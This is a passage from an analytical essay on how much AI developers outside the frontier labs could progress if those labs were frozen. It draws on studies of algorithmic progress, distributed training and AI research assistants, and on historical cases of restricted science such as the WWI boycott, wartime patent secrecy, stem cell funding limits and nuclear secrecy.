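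For a tiny budget of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the same period, or about 1.3-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold that *Meek Models* assumed. Using that rate in the earlier arithmetic for a developer on a fixed budget would lower the independent rate from 0.52 to about 0.23. But a modern AI chip performs 10^16 operations in less than a minute, so real followers should do better than this. A company with a tenth of the frontier's compute loses about half of the transformer's advantage.

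Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may also come from growing compute budgets, which let the leaders get more out of the transformer each year. Followers already use transformers, so as their own compute grew, they would get the same gains without new ideas. If a rule also held their compute constant, those gains would stop.

### How far the result can be trusted

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Typical training runs in 2023 used at least tens of thousands of times as much compute as the largest of these experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion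 is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

The experiments cover only pre-training and only methods known by 2023. Reasoning models came later, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that their benefit was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute. There are also only two past examples of large, scale-dependent changes, and this history can't rule out a new method that works well on little compute.

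In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues reached a similar view from different experiments at the University of Chicago. They distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They tested both kinds in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Method | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
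|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models would keep improving even if compute stopped growing, although the most important advances have depended on compute.

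Their data support the second point better than the first. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. The dependent methods may have done even better in the larger model than the table suggests, because both ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which under the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. But two sizes so close together can't establish a trend, and the team had too little compute to train the models fully.

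### Where useful methods came from

A developer may need a lot of compute to benefit from a method but very little to discover it. The transformer is the best example. According to Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), all the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though several of those needed many chips to test. Barnett found that compute caps alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress,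 even though he favours trading some speed for safety.

Many of the cheaper methods came from outside the largest companies:

| Method | Where it came from | Compute for original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015), for splitting text into tokens | British academics | 9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| AdamW (2017), for adjusting weights | German academics | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | A Chinese company | 9.6 × 10^19 |
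| FlashAttention (2022), for using chips efficiently | American academics | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla rule (2022) | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024), for saving memory | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Academics produced seven of the 36 innovations and companies produced the other 29. Six of the 36 came from China, five of them from DeepSeek, though Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Only five methods appear in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Two are academic (byte-pair encoding and AdamW), and a third, rotary embedding, came from a Chinese company other than DeepSeek. Researchers outside the frontier labs have therefore contributed some of the field's basic tools, and could presumably keep doing so during a freeze.

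But the costs in Barnett's list underestimate what research takes. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests of whether the method still worked in larger models. The list also omits everything that closed labs invented and kept secret. It gives every item equal weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress to two innovations.

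The compute needed for research is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that growth continued, a typical innovation of this kind would need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100 chips by 2028. A company like DeepSeek could afford that, since it is a quarter of the compute Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-R1, but most university groups could not.

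Researchers may also need large-scale compute to recognise a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small model. A university group might invent an architecture as important as the transformer and abandon it because the first results were poor. A freeze would stop the developers best able to test it at larger scale.

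### How much compute followers have

University researchers often work with very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The Chicago team stopped training after 50,000 steps, though the full-size version of its model needs about 600,000. This much compute is enough to measure past progress and to invent small improvements, but not to test anything near the frontier.

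Epoch AI estimates that Chinese and open-weight developers have roughly a tenth of the frontier labs' compute. Having less compute may push them to try risky ideas that save a lot of it, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving attention and its GRPO algorithm. A frontier lab has more to lose if an untested method ruins a very large training run. But the frontier labs can run more experiments and pay for more of the best researchers. Epoch AI notes that scaling laws, modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and doubts that developers with less compute will out-innovate them.

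If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the speed of progress depends on how fast a developer's compute and methods improve. A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore progress at the same speed, about ten months behind. To match the leaders' former pace, followers would have to expand their compute just as quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chinese developers would struggle to sustain that growth under chip export controls.

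Followers could grow faster if they took over chips that the frontier labs no longer needed. At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centres held about 300,000. A follower that rented 2% of the world's total could have matched the largest data centre, at least in number of chips.

### Training over the internet

A government that wanted to stop followers as well would probably watch large data centres, which are few and easy to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways training could spread beyond a single site. Large companies can link several of their own data centres, as they have already done for some frontier models, but there would still be few companies to watch. Volunteers can also pool their machines over the internet without central control.

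The obstacle for volunteers is communication between their machines. In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates after every step. On home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A method called DiLoCo needs about 500 times less communication because each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its accumulated changes.

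DiLoCo loses some efficiency with more groups of machines. Going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

Developers can also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports more than 146-fold compression in training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join or leave during the run. The model was competitive with conventionally trained models of similar scale, and its developers released the weights.

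That run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Training Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary figures, took about a thousand times as much. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the gap to the newest models is probably larger.

Training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, much faster than frontier training. If both trends held, it would catch up around mid-2031. But Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest runs Epoch AI had already counted, and growth at that rate needs more and more people to contribute hardware.

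Epoch AI looked at other volunteer networks to estimate the most compute a volunteer AI project might gather. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had the largest volunteer computing network ever. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. An AI network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, $30 billion, could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin pays its participants. Epoch AI thinks internet projects are unlikely to gather frontier-scale compute this decade.

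Two developments could make such networks more useful. *Agora* (2026) presents a system for consumer graphics cards that splits the model into stages, so no single card has to hold all of it. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines, because they can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while they download the newest one. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. After a freeze, volunteers could do the same with the best open-weight model then available.

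Internet training probably adds little to the independent rate while companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek remain free to train models. It would matter more if a rule stopped those companies too, because volunteers would be among the hardest developers to find.

### AI research assistants

AI models now help design and run experiments, which could let followers do more with limited compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them.

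In each attempt, the model under test proposed an experiment, a separate coding model carried it out, and the first model used the result to decide what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip. Every attempt used the same coding model, so differences in programming skill did not affect the scores. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of these attempts as the baseline.

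Researchers measured how much compute each model needed to match an expert's result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt by the model cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

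The quality of the final results improved more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, the models' scores at the end of the 40 hours doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have improved mainly by reaching a good result sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found that the models had tuned, combined or modified known methods. None of the submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the reason may be the task more than the limits of AI, since forty hours on one chip leaves little room for invention.

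These conditions are closer to a university group's than to a frontier lab's, so the results are especially relevant to followers. The conditions also limit what an assistant can find. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the improvements that show up on a single chip are mostly small ones that work at every scale. An assistant that found them twice as fast would run out of them sooner, and it would still need larger-scale tests to make bigger discoveries.

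The tasks are also tidier than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. TasteVal also does not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to propose research based on publications up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This test may be too harsh, since it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody published. People also disagree about such judgements. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which compares proposals for AI safety research, human researchers agree with the official answers only an estimated 77% of the time.

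### Whether assistants help followers catch up

Followers can already use the leaders' models as assistants. They could keep doing so during a freeze on training if the frontier labs kept selling access, and they would still have open-weight models if the labs stopped. The multiplier doubles every three months, so the leaders' multiplier is 2 to 2.5 times that of a model three or four months behind. The best open-weight models would therefore be about as efficient as the human experts when the leaders' model was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts. This assumes that open-weight models trail by as much in research as on general tests, but Epoch AI suspects that they do worse on private tests like this one.

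While the frontier labs are still doing research, AI assistants may widen their lead, because these labs have the best models first and can afford to run many more copies. Epoch AI expects this effect to become important within a few years, even if the gap in compute stays the same. A rule that limited releases but not research would strengthen the effect, because the leading labs could use assistants that nobody else had. Under a freeze, the leaders would stop advancing while followers kept the assistants they already had.

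The independent rate might then rise over time, as each new model helped followers build the next. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to see when algorithmic progress could sustain itself. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham's group considers plausible. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. AI companies already use most of their research and training compute for experiments, so they could well exceed that share. On this model, followers would have to automate nearly all of their research before better AI assistants could sustain their progress without help from the frontier labs.

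## What happened to science when access to leading research was cut off

Economists have measured what happened when wars and governments cut researchers off from leading research, though nobody has yet cut AI developers behind the frontier off from the leading labs. Economists treat these events as natural experiments because something outside science changed conditions for some researchers but not for others. The unaffected researchers show roughly what would have happened without the change.

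A restriction can reduce the output of the restricted researchers and of other people who relied on their work. In the delay model, the first loss corresponds to s, the share of their old speed that frontier labs keep under a restriction, and the second corresponds to r, the independent rate. A study that measures one loss provides little evidence about the other.

### When researchers lose access to others' work

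Before 1914, scientists in Germany had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The First World War then split Western science into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted those in the Central camp and kept them out of most international conferences. The boycott weakened during the 1920s and ended in June 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library to show how the First World War slowed the flow of information. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in 1923 it still took about 100. The share of scientists' references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% compared with references to work from their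 own country. The cause was probably lack of access rather than hostility, because references to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on research from home. Their main example is biochemistry and biology in the United States. The table shows the origin of the leading research that each field cited before the war.

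| Source of leading research | US biochemists | US biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy camp, mainly Germany | 32% | 6% |
| Allied countries, mainly Britain | 12% | 27% |
| United States | 56% | 67% |

The full analysis follows 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and counts their papers in 160 leading journals. It implies that after 1914, American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year than if they had fared like American biologists. Physicists in Italy, who had relied on research from the enemy camp more than almost anyone, published 55% fewer than scientists who had relied only on research from home. The gap opened soon after 1914 and had not closed by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

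Access to the best work mattered most. Losing access to the most-cited 1% of papers did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. In fields as dependent on the lost research as American biochemistry, the estimated chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell to about zero. Such papers are rare, however, and within the margin of error the fall could have been only a quarter as large.

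The war also disrupted research in other ways. But the results held when Iaria and colleagues controlled for war deaths and for fighting on a country's territory, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

This study measures the loss to people who relied on others' research, so it bears on r. If papers were a good measure of progress, a 33% loss would mean an independent rate of 0.67, and a 55% loss would mean 0.45. In the worked example with a four-month lag and a level twelve months beyond the frozen frontier, the delays would be about 10 and 19 months. The standard error on the 33% estimate is consistent with a loss anywhere from about 9% to 57%. These independent rates are probably too high for a complete cut-off, because American biochemists lost only one of their sources and could still read British and American research.

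Researchers can use patent secrecy orders to trace the effect of withholding particular ideas. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might harm national defence. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the Second World War, on inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all of them in November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the effects of these orders, excluding the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret.

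Officials chose unusually important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret and open patents would be misleading. But the secrecy orders all ended at about the same time, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for years, while one from 1945 stayed secret only for months. Gross therefore compared secret patents from each year with open ones of the same year and technical class, and looked at how the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

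Secret patents filed in 1945 by inventors without wartime research contracts were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Nearly all the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original. Inventors eventually took up the long-secret ideas, but a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. Inventors' citations of their own earlier patents showed no such effect, which suggests that others cited the long-secret patents less because they lacked information, not because the ideas were worse.

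Gross found no drop in follow-on invention for the work of the government's wartime research contractors. These contractors could get permission to share secrets, especially with military suppliers, so even a narrow channel between organisations may prevent much of the damage. Patents only began to print citations in 1947, so citation counts miss the earliest follow-on work, but Gross got similar results by tracking new technical words. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, matched secret patents with similar open ones under the peacetime law that replaced the wartime orders. They also found a large drop in follow-on invention that continued after secrecy ended.

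### When access improves

The same effect should appear in reverse when outsiders gain access. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice: Cre-lox mice, which let scientists study what a gene does in a particular organ, and Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association, academics had to buy costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, negotiated agreements that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

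*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research increased significantly after access improved, mainly because scientists explored more varied directions. New researchers also entered the field. The study found no fall in the creation of new mice, although losing the ability to charge for access could have discouraged inventors.

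The effect was not limited to newly engineered mice. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* tracks papers about engineered mice published from 1992 to 1994. The work that cites a paper usually becomes less varied as the paper ages, but for Cre-lox and Onco mice, the number of new keywords in that work began to rise again in the late 1990s.

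Like the boycott study, this study concerns people who rely on others' work. It suggests that limited access narrows the range of ideas they try. That would matter a great deal to AI developers who trail the leaders if they had to make progress on their own.

A change in patent law suggests the same. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) explains that American applicants could once keep an application secret until the patent was granted, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the law generally required publication after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, fearing that it would stifle invention. *Patent publication and innovation*, published by CEPR, a European network of economists, reports that patenting and research spending rose after the change. This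 is weaker evidence about r, because earlier publication can also help inventors in other ways, such as by attracting licensees.

### What restricted researchers do

In 1998 a group at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The method destroyed embryos, so public funding was controversial. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to work on cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still use private or state money to create and study new lines, but those who also received federal funds had to do this work in separate laboratories.

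In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern compared human embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American researchers had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the government placed no special limits on RNA interference. Furman and colleagues counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then compared American and foreign output in each field before and after the policy.

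American stem cell output fell 51% below the expected level in 2001, while scientists were still waiting for the decision on federal funding. It was 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable.

The recovery happened in two ways. The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions did so only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Americans also worked with colleagues abroad, where the rules were often looser. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy after that.

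This study measures the restricted group's own loss. If we read its result as a value for s, s is about 0.4 in 2002 and 2003 and 0.7 in the following four years. But Furman and colleagues measured American output against foreign output, so the estimate would be too large if foreign scientists also suffered from having less American work to build on, and too small if they took the Americans' place. The study also counts citations to the founding papers, so it misses research that started from entirely new methods.

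The policy was also much milder than a ban. It left the existing cell lines open to federal funding, and private money roughly matched public money in the years that followed. A legal limit on training AI models would leave fewer ways around it, at least inside the country that imposed it. But the foreign collaborations suggest that restricted researchers might take their skills to groups abroad, in which case the limit would lower s but raise r.

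Secrecy orders had a more lasting effect on the companies that received them. Gross found that the larger the share of a company's wartime applications that the Patent Office ordered secret, the less likely the company was to patent in the same technical areas after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended. Some companies may have kept their inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them. Gross thinks they did less research, because the effect was strongest among small companies and trade secrecy is more typical of large ones. The effect was also stronger among companies without government research contracts.

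The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched DuPont's catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared there, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

This matters for proposals that would let frontier labs train models but not release them, because companies that cannot sell what they invent have less reason to keep inventing. Frontier labs are large and could still sell to governments, so they may resemble the companies that secrecy orders hurt least.

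### How soon someone else finds a withheld result

The loss to followers also depends on whether someone else would have made the missing discovery anyway. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that most discoveries are "multiples", meaning that several people make them independently, or would have if the first had not published. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four or more.

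A simple chance model, which is not Merton's own, turns these counts into a rough probability. Suppose that many people try to make each discovery, and each has a small, independent chance of success. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, and Merton's ratio of triples to pairs implies an average of 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. If one team withheld its result, the chance that at least one other would find it is

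1 − e^(−0.85) = 57%.

The 57% is probably too high for a typical discovery. The model predicts about 11 discoveries with exactly four discoverers and almost none with six or more, but Merton and Barber counted 17 and 11. Some discoveries were evidently within reach of many people, so the chance for the rest is lower. A list of known multiples is also a biased sample, because historians notice famous cases more readily. The 57% also sets no limit on the time between discoveries. In about a third of Merton and Barber's cases, the discoveries were ten or more years apart, and in about a fifth they were a year or less apart.

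Merton could not count the projects that scientists abandoned after a rival published. In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a way to observe some of them. Biologists who work out a protein's structure deposit it in a shared database, which usually keeps the details confidential until publication. Hill and Stein looked for teams that had separately deposited the same structure before either result became public. The team that lost the race was only about 2.5% less likely to publish, and its papers received about 20% fewer citations.

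In these races, withholding the winner's result would have delayed science very little, because a rival had already done the work. But Hill and Stein selected cases with a rival, so we cannot tell from their results how often one exists. A protein structure is also an unusually clear target, because many teams can know they want it before anyone has it. This was not true of the transformer.

Gross's data on wartime secrecy are weak evidence that outsiders were slower to rediscover secret inventions. Until 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than new words from open patents. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped. If outsiders had been making the same inventions and publishing them, some of that rise should have come earlier. But the Patent Office would probably have ordered a second inventor's application kept secret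 too, so rediscoveries could have happened without appearing in the data.

### How far these results apply to AI

AI research spreads much faster than the research in these studies did. A German journal took almost four weeks to reach Harvard even in peacetime, while an AI paper or an open-weight model is available worldwide within minutes. Followers are therefore used to building on work that is only weeks or months old, and a cut-off would probably affect them sooner. But they might not recover correspondingly faster. American stem cell research took several years to recover, partly because universities had to raise money and build separate laboratories, and it would still take time to raise money or build a data centre for AI.

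None of these studies involves anything quite like compute. If followers' progress comes mostly from using more chips, much of it would continue without new ideas from the leaders, and r could be higher than the boycott suggests. But without the leaders' results to guide them, followers would use more of their limited compute on failed experiments, which would lower r. The evidence on scale-dependent innovations makes this second effect more worrying, since some of the most valuable methods are hard to recognise in small experiments.

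Commercial motives could help the followers. The scientists in the boycott study were academics, who gained no new customers when they lost touch with Germany. A freeze of the frontier labs would leave a large market to whichever follower improved fastest, and investors might then fund research that nobody pays for while copying is cheaper. Under the wartime secrecy orders, companies had the opposite incentive and left a field once they could not profit from it.

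A cut-off is more damaging because there are so few frontier labs. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists depended most on a small amount of the very best work, and in AI a few companies produce much of that work. Those companies are also the most likely to rediscover each other's results, as DeepMind and Google were with GPT-3. The others would probably replace one lab's discoveries quickly if it stopped, but if all of them stopped, the remaining developers would be less likely to find each result, and some of the largest discoveries might be delayed for years.

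## Attempts to restrict nuclear, cryptographic and biological research

Scientists and governments have also tried to restrict particular lines of dual-use research because they feared what others might do with the results. The limits on stem cell funding, by contrast, had ethical motives, and the patent secrecy orders covered many kinds of military inventions. The best-known attempts to restrict dual-use research were in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. These fields differ in how much material and equipment a newcomer needs, with biology between the other two. An atomic bomb requires a rare material that only a huge industrial effort can produce, while anyone with an ordinary computer can use a new method of encryption.

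### Szilard's campaign to withhold fission papers

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. In such a reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons, particles that split further atoms. In 1935, Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction was unworkable and that secrecy was alien to science.

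News of the discovery of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939 and made the danger more concrete. Physicists now needed to know whether a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Only two groups were testing this, one with Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and the other led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls writing to Joliot on 2 February to suggest discussing such results privately instead of publishing them. He said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything, but weeks passed without a cable. In March the French group published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

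Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority vote and asked an American journal to hold back the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and so did another American group that had been studying fission.

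Joliot refused in early April. According to Weart, Joliot's group believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. They also worried about losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had led them to think that Americans had already published the same discovery. The request might have been more persuasive if Fermi or another leading physicist had made it, but as far as the French knew, it came from two refugees on the edge of the profession.

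Szilard wanted to keep the Columbia group's results secret even without French cooperation. He argued that Joliot would have to give in eventually, because the Americans could read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs. The Columbia official who had to decide thought secrecy was hopeless, and the group published. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate was somewhat too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

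According to the official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), publication continued fairly freely in America for about another year. Opinion changed as German troops overran France. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what the journals published on fission, without government involvement.

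Weart suggests that publishing one withheld result might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi reluctantly kept the measurement secret. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and chose a much scarcer material that they never got enough of. British, French and Soviet physicists also neglected carbon.

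The effect on Germany is uncertain, however, because its leaders never made a serious attempt to build a bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a 1942 meeting where the armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he needed. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and the minister concluded that the physicists were not serious. Better data on carbon would not necessarily have changed that.

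### What the silence revealed

Withholding nuclear research also drew attention to it. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project, according to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

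The effect of his letter is unclear. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Holloway says that Soviet leaders did nothing with it at first, because German troops were approaching Moscow and the head of the secret police suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. It became a crash programme only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, which proved to everyone that a bomb was possible.

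A frontier lab that stopped publishing on some subject could give a similar hint, but it would help only followers who already had the skill to act on it. Flerov belonged to a strong community of Soviet physicists who had worked on chain reactions before the war. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without spying, though more slowly.

### Uranium and the limits of secrecy

By June 1945 the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but the Soviets did not know where to find enough uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had tried to keep the world's supply in Western hands. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the known uranium and thorium.

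Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American decisions on diplomacy and demobilisation came to depend on forecasts of how long the atomic monopoly would last. Groves expected it to last up to 20 years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Once uranium was a priority, prospectors found it in places where nobody had looked, including large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

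Holloway reports that Soviet scientists, who were short of uranium, found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945. The project's scientific director reckoned that this find had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, argues that the main obstacles to building a bomb are material, according to World History Encyclopedia's review of the book. He told D'Agostino (2021) that written information, or the lack of it, seldom explains why a country succeeded or failed in getting nuclear weapons, and that failures had more to do with cost, politics, treaties and sabotage. After the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, similarly wanted controls to focus more on nuclear materials than on documents, according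 to Wilson's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (2021).

Secrecy could still have delayed other countries' nuclear programs. In a discussion below his post *Why spy?* (2015), Wellerstein writes that generals like Groves would have argued that a country starting from nothing has to rediscover many industrial tricks, which takes time and money. He says this argument isn't crazy but evidence for it is hard to find. Even the value of Soviet spying is difficult to measure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves.

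### The Nth Country Experiment and the *Progressive* case

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began an experiment to find out what outsiders could do without secret information. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources, and a third joined later. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that experts' facial expressions could not give them clues.

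They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. A senior member of the laboratory later told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, warns against treating the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. The government has blacked out most of the laboratory's evaluation, and the readable passages suggest that the physicists were overconfident. Documents that the National Security Archive published later make it look more likely that they succeeded. A State Department notice called the design workable, and the laboratory's introduction to its briefings described the experiment as a success. But nobody built or tested the weapon. The participants also ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they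 knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

The experiment also showed that design would be a small part of the work of making a bomb. The laboratory estimated that a country would need to spend about $60 million building plants to make the material for its bombs, and then several hundred people and about $10 million a year to run them. Keeping the design secret would, at most, have left a country to do work that three good physicists could do.

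Hydrogen bombs are far more powerful than atomic bombs and depend on a less obvious idea. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports that the physicist Hans Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets, but said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect". American scientists had the key idea in 1951 and tested it in November 1952. Soviet scientists tested their own version three years later.

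In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, tried to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had little training in physics and no access to secret documents, but according to Wilson he had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles. The government sued and won a temporary ban, but then dropped the case, and the article appeared about seven months late. The lawsuit drew attention to the article and confirmed that some of Morland's guesses were right. It also inspired others to search for nuclear secrets. One student found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake.

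### Whether know-how can be lost

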